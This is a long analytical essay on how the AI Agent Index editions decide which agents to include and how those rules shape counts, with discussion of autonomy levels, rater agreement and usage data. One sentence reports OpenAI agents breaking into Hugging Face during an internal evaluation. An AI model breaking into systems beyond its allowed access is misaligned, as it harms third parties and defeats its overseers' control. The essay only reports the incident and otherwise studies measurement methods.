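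As products improve, more of them pass a fixed test, until it excludes almost nothing that anyone would have proposed for the catalogue. The requirement of three tool calls already comes close to this for products built on leading models. A moving threshold has the opposite weakness, because the number of entries could stay flat for years while every product became more capable, and a reader who saw only the counts would conclude that little had happened.

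Whether a fixed or a rising threshold is better depends on what the catalogue is for. Someone who wants to know whether agents are spreading needs a fixed threshold, because otherwise a change in the count could come from a change in the threshold. A regulator with time to examine only twenty products would do better with a rising threshold, which would keep the selection among the most agentic products available.

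A catalogue can serve both readers if it raises its minimum for tool calls only occasionally and announces each change. In the year of a change, the compilers would apply the old and new rules to the same candidates and publish both counts. Statistical offices do something similar when they update the basket of goods behind a price index. The minimum should therefore go up at some point, but raising it without notice would do more harm than keeping an outdated test.

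### Whether IBM's watsonx crossed the line

IBM's watsonx seems to have been excluded from one edition and included in the next, which would make it a good test of how the threshold changed. Casper and colleagues name "IBM WatsonX" among the systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. Staufer and colleagues count "IBM watsonx" among the enterprise platforms in their Index whose agents can run without human involvement once a business has deployed them.

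The names probably refer to different things. IBM uses watsonx as a brand for a family of products, including tools for building models and managing data. The 2025 list of candidates includes "IBM watsonx Orchestrate", a platform for building and running agents that automate business tasks. The shorter name in the findings appears to be an abbreviation of this, but Casper and colleagues don't specify which part of the family they assessed.

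Even if both teams looked at Orchestrate, IBM could have added features in the year between their decisions. The later team also judged each platform by the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. The two decisions therefore don't show that the threshold for agency fell.

ChatGPT is better documented because Casper and colleagues recorded what the earlier version could do. Many more such comparisons would be possible if a catalogue gave the exact product name, version and date for each system it rejected.

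### The same argument about democracy

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether to classify countries as democracies and non-democracies or to rate how democratic they are. David Collier and Robert Adcock reviewed the dispute in *Democracy and Dichotomies* (1999).

Kenneth Bollen was a leading advocate of measuring democracy by degree. He and others objected that a yes-or-no measure groups countries with very different levels of democracy and separates borderline cases that hardly differ. In a catalogue of agents, a minimum total of 11 would likewise group Copilot Agents with Operator, which scores three points higher, and separate it from Deep Research, which scores one point lower.

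On the other side, Adam Przeworski and his colleagues held that a regime in which nobody can contest elections isn't democratic to any degree, however well it scores on other things, because those things depend on elections being contestable. One can say the same of a system with no means of acting, since better planning won't give it any. Osmond and Jego also take this side, holding that a system either has the loop of reasoning, acting and observing or lacks it.

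Giovanni Sartori, who also defended the dichotomy, thought that researchers should first decide which countries are democracies and then ask how democratic those countries are. Collier and Adcock themselves argued that the choice should depend on the research question. Researchers who study transitions to democracy as distinct events need a yes-or-no measure to date them, while those who study gradual erosion need a measure of degree.

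In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002), Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen examined the main democracy datasets then in use. They criticized the compilers of several for adding or multiplying scores without a theory to justify it, and urged researchers to publish the separate scores so that others could combine them differently.

Tatu Vanhanen's index of democracy multiplies a measure of competition between parties by a measure of participation in elections. In an invented example, a one-party state scores 0 for competition and 60 for participation, and a country with real competition but a tiny electorate scores 50 and 8. Averaging gives them 30 and 29, while multiplying and dividing by 100 gives them 0 and 4, which reverses their order. Multiplication treats both components as necessary, so a high score on one can't make up for a zero on the other, as it can in an average. Multiplying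 Wissuchek and Zschech's scores would give 0 to every product except Operator.

Democracy researchers have also had to deal with standards that change over time. Swiss men gained the vote nationally in 1848 and Swiss women in 1971. Researchers who judge each period by the standards of its day can date Swiss democracy from 1848, but those who apply today's standard throughout must date it from 1971.

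The case for a threshold is stronger for AI systems than for countries. There are about 200 countries, and lists of them are easy to find, so a researcher who prefers degrees to a threshold can score them all. No such list exists for AI systems, so even a cataloguer who accepts that agency comes in degrees has to decide which systems to score.

### A low bar with the degree recorded

Catalogue compilers could set a low threshold for entry and record how far each system exceeds it, so that readers can apply a stricter standard of their own. Sartori's order of work suggests this compromise, and Bent's proposal follows the same pattern.

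The 2025 Index by Staufer and colleagues requires a minimum level of autonomy and also records each product's level. A reader who cares only about agents that can run almost unsupervised can therefore pick out those that reach L4. The Index doesn't record levels for the other three criteria. It describes each product's tools and memory in words but gives no level for planning or versatility, so nobody can tighten those requirements without grading the products again.

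Recording degrees makes mistakes at the threshold less harmful. If compilers wrongly admit a weak system, readers can see its low ratings, but they have no such warning about strong systems that a strict rule wrongly leaves out. Other researchers can also use published ratings to test whether a finding holds under a different rule, as Munck and Verkuilen wanted for measures of democracy.

The main objection is the work of documenting more systems, but compilers could limit it by rating all 95 candidates on the four agency criteria and completing the full set of 45 fields only for the 30 that meet the stricter rule. That would take 380 ratings and 1,350 field entries, or 1,730 items in total, against 4,275 for documenting every candidate in full. Staufer and colleagues have already done some of the extra work, since they had to screen the candidates. Their paper names all 95 and marks the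 ones they included, but the list has no ratings and doesn't show which criterion each rejected product failed.

Even a low threshold affects the headline count, which is the only figure many readers will see. Compilers can reduce this problem by reporting proportions separately for weaker and stronger agents. They can also choose a low threshold that isn't arbitrary. The two conditions from the worked example, that a system works out its own steps and can act on them, would exclude chatbots and fixed workflows without requiring any particular level of skill.

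Ratings could also turn the catalogue into a ranking. Casper and colleagues refused to produce scorecards for developers, partly because they feared that companies would disclose information selectively to look good. An added risk with agency ratings is that readers will mistake a high rating for praise. Staufer and colleagues point out that more autonomy is "not necessarily better", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless strict limits apply. A catalogue could sensibly publish the ratings side by side, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do in their profiles, without a total score.

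## Filters for impact and availability, and what counts as one agent

A system can meet every criterion for agency and still not qualify for the 2025 Index, because only four of the Index's ten conditions concern agency. A system must also meet at least one of the three conditions on impact and all three on practicality. Compilers must also decide what counts as one system, since a company can sell the same technology under one name or several.

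### The impact conditions

Outsiders can seldom find out how many users an agent has or how many actions it takes, so Staufer and colleagues used three substitutes to measure impact.

| Condition | What a system needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Public interest | At least 10,000 Google searches or, for an open-source project, 20,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code |
| Market significance | A developer worth at least $1 billion |
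| Developer significance | A developer that is covered by the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), or has signed either of two sets of safety commitments, one international and one Chinese |

Claude Code meets all three conditions. According to its entry, it had 348,625 searches in its peak month and 50,700 GitHub stars, and Anthropic was valued at $183 billion. Anthropic is also on three of the lists.

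Counting searches is difficult because many products have ordinary words for names. Perplexity's browser is called Comet, for example, but someone who searches Google for "comet" may be looking for information about astronomy. The compilers had GPT-5.2 propose unambiguous phrases, such as "perplexity comet browser", and combined the estimates for the top five. They don't specify the period in which a product needs 10,000 searches. A product with 1,000 searches a month would pass if the threshold applied to the whole year, but not if it applied to the best month.

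Two of the three conditions concern the developer, not the agent, so a very large company's products pass however few people use them. Alibaba's Mobile-Agent appears to rank last among the candidates in Staufer and colleagues' chart of search volume, but Alibaba is worth far more than $1 billion. Browser Use, from a start-up of the same name, also ranks low in that chart, but it seems to have qualified through its GitHub stars. It apparently has more of them than Claude Code.

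In practice, the impact conditions can exclude only smaller developers' products, so whether a large company's product is included depends on the other seven conditions. Amazon had at least three products among the 95 candidates (Bedrock Agents, Nova Act and Q Business) and none in the final list.

Prominence also influenced which products became candidates. The compilers asked chatbots for the "most significant" agents, and one prompt told Claude to focus on agents that many people used or talked about, or that came from notable companies. They then compared the results with the 2024 Index, a research leaderboard and AIAgentsList.com, which should have caught some omissions. Still, the search could have missed an agent that did important work without attracting attention, and even if someone had suggested that agent, it could have failed the impact conditions.

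### Public availability and ease of use

The first practicality condition is that the product is available to the public, which excludes limited pre-releases and tools that a company uses only internally. The second, deployability, is that the agent works off the shelf, with minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise. The third is that the agent is general-purpose, which excludes specialized agents.

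The deployability criterion is meant to separate finished agents from frameworks, which are code kits that programmers use to build agents. This is presumably why the Index includes OpenAI's AgentKit, which lets customers assemble an agent on a visual canvas, but not its Agent SDK, which is a kit for programmers.

It is less clear whether command-line tools meet the rule. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI accept requests in plain English, so users don't need to program. But many people have never opened a terminal, and someone who can't read the commands a tool proposes can't easily judge whether to approve them. The three tools pass if "no software engineering expertise" means that a novice could get work done with them, but they might not if it means that a novice could supervise them.

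### The 2024 decision graph

The published rules of the 2024 Index set no minimum for searches, stars or company value. Casper and colleagues used a decision graph, a chain of questions that determines whether to include each candidate. Several of the questions are about what kind of thing the candidate is.

The graph excluded bare language models, such as Meta's Llama 3.2, and the unnamed baseline systems that researchers build to try out a new benchmark. If developers had built a framework around a flagship system that met the criteria, the graph listed the flagship. It excluded all other frameworks, including AutoGPT, Dust and Lindy.

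A candidate also had to be open source or deployed for commercial or other consequential use. Open-source systems had to be competitive off the shelf, which excluded those that were too old or too narrow. Casper and colleagues left out ReAct, a research system from 2022, because they wanted to document what people could usefully run at the end of 2024, even though many later agents adopted its alternation of reasoning and acting.

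The two editions treat several kinds of candidate differently.

| Candidate | 2024 Index | 2025 Index |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for programmers | Out, unless it has a qualifying flagship system | Out |
| Agent builder that needs no programming | No separate rule | Can qualify through the agents that customers make with it |
| Academic system | Can qualify if it is open source and competitive off the shelf | Must also meet an impact condition and be usable by non-programmers |
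| System announced but not yet released | Out, except at the compilers' discretion | Out |

The last step of the 2024 graph let the compilers include a system that didn't strictly meet the criteria. They report using this step only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet deployed externally, and they name two, OpenAI's o3 and Google's browser agent Project Mariner.

The o3 entry required two exceptions. The public couldn't use o3 at the end of 2024, and it is a reasoning model, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against listing models. The compilers excluded OpenAI's Operator because it came out after the cut-off date, whereas OpenAI had already announced o3 by 31 December.

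There is a reasonable case for this discretion, since a catalogue published in February 2025 would have seemed out of date without the most discussed systems of the previous December, and Casper and colleagues disclosed what they had done. But a second team couldn't reproduce the decisions from the rules. The exception also favoured companies that were already prominent, because an unknown developer's announcement would probably not have received the same treatment.

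The 2025 rules have no such step. Project Mariner was a candidate again but isn't in the final list, possibly because of the rule against limited pre-releases. The later team still had to use judgement, but in applying terms such as "general-purpose" and "minimal configuration".

### One system or several

The 2024 Index gave each named system one entry. In an invented example from Casper and colleagues, "HelpfulAgent1.1" and "HelpfulAgent1.2" would share an entry, as would versions of HelpfulAgent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without this rule, a developer who released monthly updates would have twelve entries after a year. But a single entry can cover versions with quite different abilities and safeguards, especially if they run on different companies' models.

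The 2025 Index adds a rule for companies that offer both ready-made agents and a tool for customers to build their own. The two share an entry if they serve comparable uses, but get separate entries if they are for different audiences, such as consumers and businesses.

Suppose a company called Aster sells a chat assistant to consumers. It also sells businesses a sales agent, a support agent, a finance agent and a tool for building other agents. All five products carry the Aster name and use the same model.

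| How the cataloguer treats Aster's products | Entries |
|---|---|
| Five configurations of one named system | 1 |
| A consumer assistant and a business platform | 2 |
| Five products, each with its own name and price | 5 |

Under the 2024 rule, a cataloguer could defend a single entry by arguing that "Aster" is the name of the system. The 2025 rule gives two entries. A directory that lists every product with its own page would give five, but this wouldn't work in the 2025 Index, because each product would have to qualify by itself and the sales, support and finance agents would probably fail the general-purpose rule. Under the merging rule, the builder's entry covers those three, so whether the Index excludes a specialist agent can depend on what else its maker sells.

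The number of entries per company also varies in the real list. The website that Casper and colleagues launched for the first Index now shows all 30 entries in the second. OpenAI has five: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent, the Atlas browser, Codex and its agent builder. Google has three, Anthropic and Perplexity have two each, and Microsoft has one. Microsoft sells other agents, but Staufer and colleagues chose to document its agent builder, Copilot Studio, rather than focus on ready-made products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

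ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent are the hardest pair to explain. ChatGPT Agent works inside ChatGPT's chat window and is meant for much the same people. The merging rule covers a ready-made agent and a builder, so it doesn't apply here, and the compilers published no rule for two ready-made agents from one company.

Separate entries make the record more precise. ChatGPT Agent has a higher range of autonomy levels than ChatGPT, and OpenAI published a separate safety document for it. But the entries share some information. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry cites terms and policies that apply to all of OpenAI, and describes the product's compliance with standards as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT". If a company has five entries, each company-wide fact counts five times in any percentage of the 30 entries.

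Product names don't determine what counts as one agent either. The final list includes Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise, which are not among the 95 candidates. The candidates do include Google's Gemini Code Assist and Agentspace, which are probably the same two products, or closely related ones, under other names. Staufer and colleagues also count "Gemini 2.5 Computer Use" among the four agents with their own safety documents, although none of the 30 entries has that name.

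A better rule would give a product its own entry if its tools, permissions or controls differ substantially from those of its siblings. ChatGPT Agent would keep its entry, since it can operate websites and asks for approval before a purchase. A new name or a slightly better model would not be enough for a separate entry. Aster's three specialists might each deserve an entry if, for example, only the finance agent could make payments. Cataloguers would still disagree about which differences are substantial, but they would be comparing what the products do.

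### The most capable configuration

Staufer and colleagues judge an agent builder by the most capable agent that a customer could "readily" configure, because each customer makes something different with it. Without such a rule, two people could correctly describe the same platform, one as a simple email sorter and the other as an agent that runs a sales department. The rule also stops a company from appearing more cautious than it is by supplying a harmless template.

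"Readily" is hard to define. A skilled programmer could make almost any of these platforms do almost anything with enough custom code, so the word has to exclude some configurations. The deployability condition suggests limiting it to what a customer can make with little configuration and no programming, though Staufer and colleagues don't draw that link explicitly.

Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms complicate the rule further by letting customers choose among different suppliers' models. A platform's most capable agent may therefore improve when another company releases a better model, and the platform's entry could become outdated even if its owner changes nothing.

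A platform's safeguards can also vary with its configuration. HubSpot's Breeze Agents require approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run without approval. In their instructions, the compilers sensibly asked for entries to describe both the default and the most capable agent, because describing only the default would understate the risk.

### Agents that a catalogue of products misses

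Some of the most consequential agents may never be sold. An AI company can use a new system for its own research and engineering long before releasing it, or never release it. Casper and colleagues warned that their Index probably under-represented systems that organizations used internally. The 2025 Index's rules exclude these systems, and Staufer and colleagues describe those inside leading AI companies as "much more opaque" than the products they documented. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were running in an internal evaluation, so a list of public products would not include them.

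Removing the public-availability condition wouldn't help much to cover internal agents, because both teams depended on public information and what developers chose to tell them. A catalogue of internal agents would need companies to report what they run, voluntarily or because the law required it.

Cut-off dates also cause omissions. The 2025 Index has no entry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became famous in early 2026, after the Index's cut-off. Staufer and colleagues do mention in their paper, published that February, that OpenClaw had arguably raised attention and concern to "new heights". The agent had previously been called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. A catalogue that treated each name as a separate system would have needed three entries within a few months.

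Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 Index includes OpenAI's Operator. It came out too late for the first and wasn't among the candidates for the second, by which time OpenAI was offering ChatGPT Agent. A yearly catalogue can miss any product that is released and withdrawn between two cut-off dates.

A fixed date is still useful, because percentages mean little if compilers describe one product as it was in March and another as it was in December, and developers can't check a draft that changes every week. A short mid-year supplement that lists new products without documenting them in full would reduce the omissions with little extra work.

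Neither edition has a separate rule for multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. If one company sells the agents together under one name, they would presumably get one entry. The totals in the two editions, 67 and 30, count products rather than running agents, so a business that runs a thousand copies of an agent doesn't add to them.

Listing products works less well when agents from different companies interact. Six of the 30 products, all enterprise platforms, support Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents communicate. A buyer's purchasing agent could use it to negotiate with a supplier's sales agent. Both agents might have accurate entries, but no entry would describe the negotiation, which neither company fully controls.

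### Whom the filters favour

The best argument for the impact and practicality conditions is that they keep the work manageable and focus it on systems that affect many people. A flaw in ChatGPT could harm millions of users, compared with perhaps a few hundred for the same flaw in an obscure agent. The public-availability condition also helps readers check the results, since they can read the same documentation and often try the product.

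The compilers acknowledge that the impact conditions favour well-funded companies and established products and may disadvantage new developers and regional innovations. They also write that measures of public interest favour consumer products over business ones. An agent built into a larger product may attract few searches under its own name even if thousands of employees use it every day.

The bias towards consumer products seems to have distorted the Index less than the bias towards highly valued developers, because enterprise platforms are its largest group. A business agent with few searches can still qualify if its developer is worth $1 billion. A small company that sells to businesses has neither the search volume nor the valuation, and it can't get GitHub stars unless it publishes a repository.

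Google searches are also a poor measure of interest in China, where most people can't normally use Google. Staufer and colleagues consulted two experts on Chinese AI, used search terms in several languages and accepted signatories of the Chinese safety commitments, which help the larger Chinese companies most. A small Chinese developer with a popular local product could still fail all three impact conditions.

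Catalogue compilers could correct part of this bias by adding a few randomly chosen agents that meet every condition except impact. Five extra entries would mean filling in 225 more fields. Five entries are too few for reliable percentages, but they could show whether small developers' agents have risks or safeguards that the famous ones lack.

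## The evidence on which a system is judged

Two people can apply the same criteria to the same product and reach different decisions because they looked at different evidence. One may have read the help pages, while the other watched a demo or used the product for an afternoon. The result also depends on how the compilers found the product.

### From a search prompt to a decision

Staufer and colleagues used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find candidates, each in a mode that searches the web at length. In one prompt, they told all three that the agents should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". People then screened the 95 candidates and in ambiguous cases filled in the full entry before deciding.

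The chatbot had to work out what the prompt meant by "agent", and it applied that definition before anyone had applied the published one. In a follow-up message to Claude, the compilers explained that by "actually agentic" they meant "all of these capabilities". They don't print the capabilities, which may have come from Claude's own reply, in which case a language model supplied part of the working definition.

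A chatbot that searches the web for agents will find many product pages and articles based on press releases. A company's description of its own product can therefore affect whether the product becomes a candidate, even though compilers are supposed to disregard advertising under the general-purpose rule.

Mistakes in the search are also harder to detect than mistakes in the screening. Anyone can read the 95 names and ask why a particular product isn't in the Index, but there is no list of the products that never came up. Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals, so they compare two separate searches to estimate how many both missed. If one search found 60 agents, another found 50, and 40 were in both, the estimated total would be 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The searches would have found 70 between them and missed about five. The estimate would probably be too low for searches done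 by chatbots, because they tend to find the same famous products, but it would still be useful. Staufer and colleagues don't report which chatbot found which candidates, so readers can't make the calculation.

Readers also have to guess why the compilers rejected a particular system. Devin and the AI Scientist, the examples of autonomy levels L4 and L5, were candidates but are not in the Index. The general-purpose rule would explain both rejections, since Devin writes software and the AI Scientist does research, but the compilers could have had another reason.

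### What the compilers inspected

Staufer and colleagues read each product's documentation, website, published papers and governance documents, such as terms of service, and looked at demos and interfaces. They ran no experiments and did not read the code of open-source agents, although seven of the 30 products have an open-source framework they could have inspected.

Documents are good evidence of features. A help page that lists an agent's tools or explains how to turn off approvals is a company's claim about its own product, but the claim is specific, and customers would soon notice if it were false. Documents are much weaker evidence of behaviour. Perplexity, for example, publishes the names its web crawlers use to identify themselves to websites. Staufer and colleagues cite a report by Cloudflare, a company that helps websites block unwanted traffic, which found that Perplexity also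 ran undeclared crawlers, absent from its documentation, that used generic names to get round such blocks.

The Index marks 227 of its 1,350 fields "None found", meaning that its compilers found no information. It uses "None" where they confirmed that a feature was absent. An inclusion decision can't preserve this distinction, because a product that can't change files and a product whose maker never mentions that it can would both fail the test for write access. The agency criteria therefore partly test how well a company documents its product.

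The compilers also used GPT-5.2 to search their entries for errors, and a person reviewed each correction it suggested. They gave each company with a product in the Index about four weeks to correct a draft. Only 23% responded, and the compilers received substantive comments on four of the 30 products. These checks could improve the entries but were unlikely to get a wrongly rejected product included, because the compilers sent drafts only to companies already in the Index. A rejected developer could still use the public feedback form.

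### Agreement between raters

At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%). This rate is low, but many of the fields, such as the product's name, website and developer, leave little room for disagreement. Reviewers are also more likely to accept an answer they can see than to reach the same answer independently.

Staufer and colleagues report no agreement figure for the inclusion decisions. The 2.7% doesn't measure agreement on inclusion, because it covers only products that had already qualified. Two people could agree almost perfectly on how to describe ChatGPT Agent and still disagree about whether Devin belongs in the catalogue.

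A figure for the inclusion decisions would have to allow for luck. Suppose two people separately choose 30 of the 95 candidates at random. They will agree on about 57% of the candidates, mostly because both will reject the same ones. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If the two people agreed on 85 of the 95 candidates, their raw agreement would be 89% and their kappa about 0.76, which most researchers would consider good. Yet their lists of 30 products would have only 25 in common, so one entry in six would depend on who chose the products.

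### Developers' labels and "agent washing"

A developer's own label is the easiest evidence to obtain, and the least trustworthy when agents are in fashion. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, popularized the term "agent washing" for rebranding chatbots, AI assistants and older automation software as agents "without substantial agentic capabilities". In a press release that June, it estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real.

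The press release gives no method for this estimate, no list of the 130 and no test for "substantial". It includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but it measured how much their organizations had invested in agentic AI, which has no bearing on how many vendors are genuine. The total number of vendors is given only as "thousands". If that means at least 2,000, at most 6.5% of vendors are genuine by Gartner's standard, and the share could be far smaller.

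Gartner also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells research and advice, and buyers who believe that most vendors mislabel their products have more reason to pay for help in choosing one. The release advertises five conferences and directs clients to a longer report, which The Stack's *Agentic froth not earned warns Gartner* cites as the source of the figure. Gartner could still be right that mislabelling is common, as Casper and colleagues' experience with customer-service products suggests, but the number 130 is at best an expert guess.

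ITPro reported that just 130 real agentic AI products exist, but Gartner had counted vendors. The difference is large, since OpenAI alone has five entries in the 2025 Index. For the same reason, Gartner's 130 vendors can't be used to confirm or contradict the Index's 30 entries.

A cataloguer can reasonably use the label "agent" to find candidates, since few companies selling a real agent would now avoid the word. But the label is very poor evidence for admitting a candidate, because the companies with the weakest products have the most to gain from using it.

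### Autonomy in the code

Source code is harder to embellish than a product page. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to score an application's autonomy from its code, without running it. They chose ten open-source applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework in which several agents can converse and use tools. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

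Many ratings depended on the system's settings. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can set an agent to ask for human input after every step, to continue until someone tells it to stop, or never to ask. The autonomy rating for human involvement is lowest for an agent that always asks and highest for one that never does.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated "higher" | Kappa |
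|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Interaction has no set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
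| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

The raters' overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. They agreed least about actions, the attribute closest to the Index's test for acting on the world. Developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so the AutoGen settings don't show everything an application can do.

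The low kappa for actions may exaggerate the disagreement, though. Eight of the ten applications got the top rating, so raters would often have agreed by chance. If each rater gave the top rating 80% of the time and the middle rating otherwise, chance agreement would be 68%, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed about 78% of the time. The same problem arises in catalogues whenever nearly every candidate passes a criterion.

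Code inspection takes few resources and avoids the danger of running an unfamiliar agent. Most developers in the study kept AutoGen's default arrangements for human oversight, which shows how much the framework's defaults matter. But the code doesn't show how the model behaves when a task goes wrong, or whether the person who is supposed to approve each step understands what they're approving. The method also requires access to the code, which rules out the 23 of 30 products in the 2025 Index that are fully closed. The study covered ten applications built with one framework, and Cihon and colleagues present it as a small pilot.

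### Autonomy in use

A company that runs an agent can see how customers use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API.

The median run in Claude Code lasted only about 45 seconds before the tool finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest runs grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

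Users also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions had all its actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when needed.

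The researchers had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from the public interface for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. They estimate that 73% of the calls had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The researchers also couldn't link separate calls into sessions, so they couldn't tell from this part of the study whether an agent made several interdependent decisions.

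Anthropic's usage data is much better evidence of ordinary use than a help page, but outsiders can't check it, and it covers only Anthropic's models. The company also has a stake in the conclusions. It advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which may well be good advice but would also suit a company that sells agents. To compare products, a cataloguer would need similar data from every developer, and only the developers can easily produce it at this scale. A later Anthropic study used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

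### Three verdicts on one product

Claude Code shows why a cataloguer has to specify which kind of autonomy a criterion refers to. A catalogue might, for example, admit only agents that work through several steps, including edits and commands, without asking for approval.

| Question | Evidence | Does Claude Code pass? |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | With auto-approve on, it plans and takes several steps alone | Yes |
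| What do its defaults allow? | It asks before it edits a file or runs a command | No |
| What do users let it do? | Full auto-approve in roughly 20% of newer users' sessions, and over 40% after long experience | Only in some sessions |

All three answers are correct. Anthropic's researchers write that autonomy emerges from the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises it, and is "not a fixed property of a model or system". A catalogue still has to list products, so its compilers must pick one answer or record all three.

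Usage is the least suitable basis for admission because it can change when the product doesn't. Suppose new users auto-approve in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, and each group accounts for half the sessions. The average is 30%. If new users' share of sessions rises to three quarters, the average drops to 25%, and the product could fall below a threshold only because it gained new users. Claude Code's user base, for example, doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

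Under the Index's rule, each system is judged in its most capable configuration, which in effect means it is judged on capability. Entries should still include default settings and usage where that information exists. A regulator worried about careless beginners, for instance, would learn more from the default settings than from the most capable configuration.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers judge a measurement by its reliability and its validity. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, which for a catalogue mostly means that two raters would agree. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Counting how often the word "autonomous" appears on a product's home page would be very reliable, since anyone would get the same count, but it would measure how the product is marketed rather than whether it is an agent. A test on which raters often disagree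 can't be very valid, because whenever one rater passes a product and another fails it, one of them must be wrong.

The Index's autonomy criterion requires at least L2, judged from public documents. Nobody has published a figure for its reliability, but there are some grounds for optimism. Staufer and colleagues made each annotator responsible for a category of fields across all the products, so the same person should have applied one understanding of the levels to the whole list. Raters also need to agree only on whether a product reaches L2. If one person puts a browser agent at L3 to L5 and another at L4 to L5, it qualifies either way. However, Cihon's team reached a kappa of only 0.65 for human involvement, even though they could look up the relevant settings in the code, and product documentation is usually vaguer than code.

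Validity is more doubtful. A level based on documents measures the controls a company describes, which are decent evidence of how independently the product could run but poor evidence of how independently it does run, since a user may approve everything without looking. The criterion also equates L2 with "intermediate" autonomy, although the definition of "intermediate" is closer to L3. Two raters who followed this rule carefully would agree that a product is L2 and admit it even though the quoted definition probably excludes it, so their agreement would not reveal the mistake.

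Compilers could test the validity of the documented levels by giving each borderline product the same few tasks and counting how often it stopped to ask for help or approval. If products with higher levels stopped less often, the levels would probably be measuring something real. Run length wouldn't be a good substitute, because a faster model finishes sooner without being any less autonomous, as Anthropic acknowledges. The testing would take some work, but only for the products where the result might change the list.

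Reliability would be easier to check. Two people could rate all 95 candidates on the four agency criteria without seeing each other's answers. That would take 760 judgements, a little over half the number of fields in the finished Index. Calculating kappa separately for each criterion would show which ones needed clearer wording.

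## How the criteria change counts and conclusions

The new inclusion rule can completely explain why, in the headline figures of the two AI Agent Indexes, universities appear to have stopped building agents in 2025. It can also explain more than half of companies' apparent shift to closed code, and it probably explains a good part of the apparent sharp rise in safety policies.

| Finding | 2024 Index | 2025 Index | Change of rule that could explain the difference |
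|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in the United States | 45 of 67 (67%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | Place of incorporation replaced the developer's location |
| Academic systems | 18 of 67 (27%) | 0 of 30 | New impact conditions, and no programming allowed |
| Specialists in software or computer use | 50 of 67 (75%) | No equivalent count | Coding-only agents no longer qualify |
| Code released | 33 of 67 (49%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | Academic systems dropped out |
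| Safety policy or framework | 13 of 67 (19%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | Impact conditions favour large developers |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 of 67 (7%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | Impact conditions favour large developers |
| External safety testing | 6 of 67 (9%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | Large developers favoured, but tests must concern the agent |
| Developers who responded to a draft | 36% | 23% | Academic groups dropped out |

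The 2024 figures come from Casper and colleagues, and most of the 2025 figures come from Staufer and colleagues. The zero for academic systems is based on a count of the entries on the website that Casper and colleagues launched, where all 30 current entries come from companies.

### What each field recorded

The compilers changed their questions as well as their inclusion rule. According to the AI Agent Index website, they kept only 9 fields unchanged, adapted 16 from older ones, added 16 and deleted 8. The remaining 4 of the newer edition's 45 fields record the values used for inclusion, such as search volume. Corresponding percentages from the two editions therefore often measure slightly different things.

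The 2024 and 2025 figures for country use different definitions. The 2024 figure is based on where the company was located or, for an academic system, on the first author's first-listed affiliation. The 2025 figure is based on where the company is incorporated, so Manus counts as a product of the Cayman Islands, although companies often incorporate there without having any local staff.

The 2024 and 2025 safety fields differ in ways that push the results in opposite directions. The 2024 figure of 13 covers systems with a formal safety policy. The 2025 field accepts company-wide safety documentation, so one document can count for every product a company sells. But the 2025 criteria for evaluations were stricter. Annotators were instructed to record tests of the agent itself and to disregard tests of the underlying model alone, unless the developer had put those in context. The 2024 agent card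 covered only whether the developer had conducted safety evaluations and what the results were.

### Universities and open code

The fall in released code, from 49% to 23%, looks like a sharp move towards secrecy. However, 16 of the 18 academic systems in the 2024 Index had released their code, and none of those groups could appear in the 2025 figure. Removing them from the earlier one gives:

(33 − 16) / (67 − 18) = 17 / 49 = 35%

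At the end of 2024, 35% of company systems had released code. About 15 of the 26 percentage points by which the share fell came from leaving out the universities, rather than from any change in companies' behaviour.

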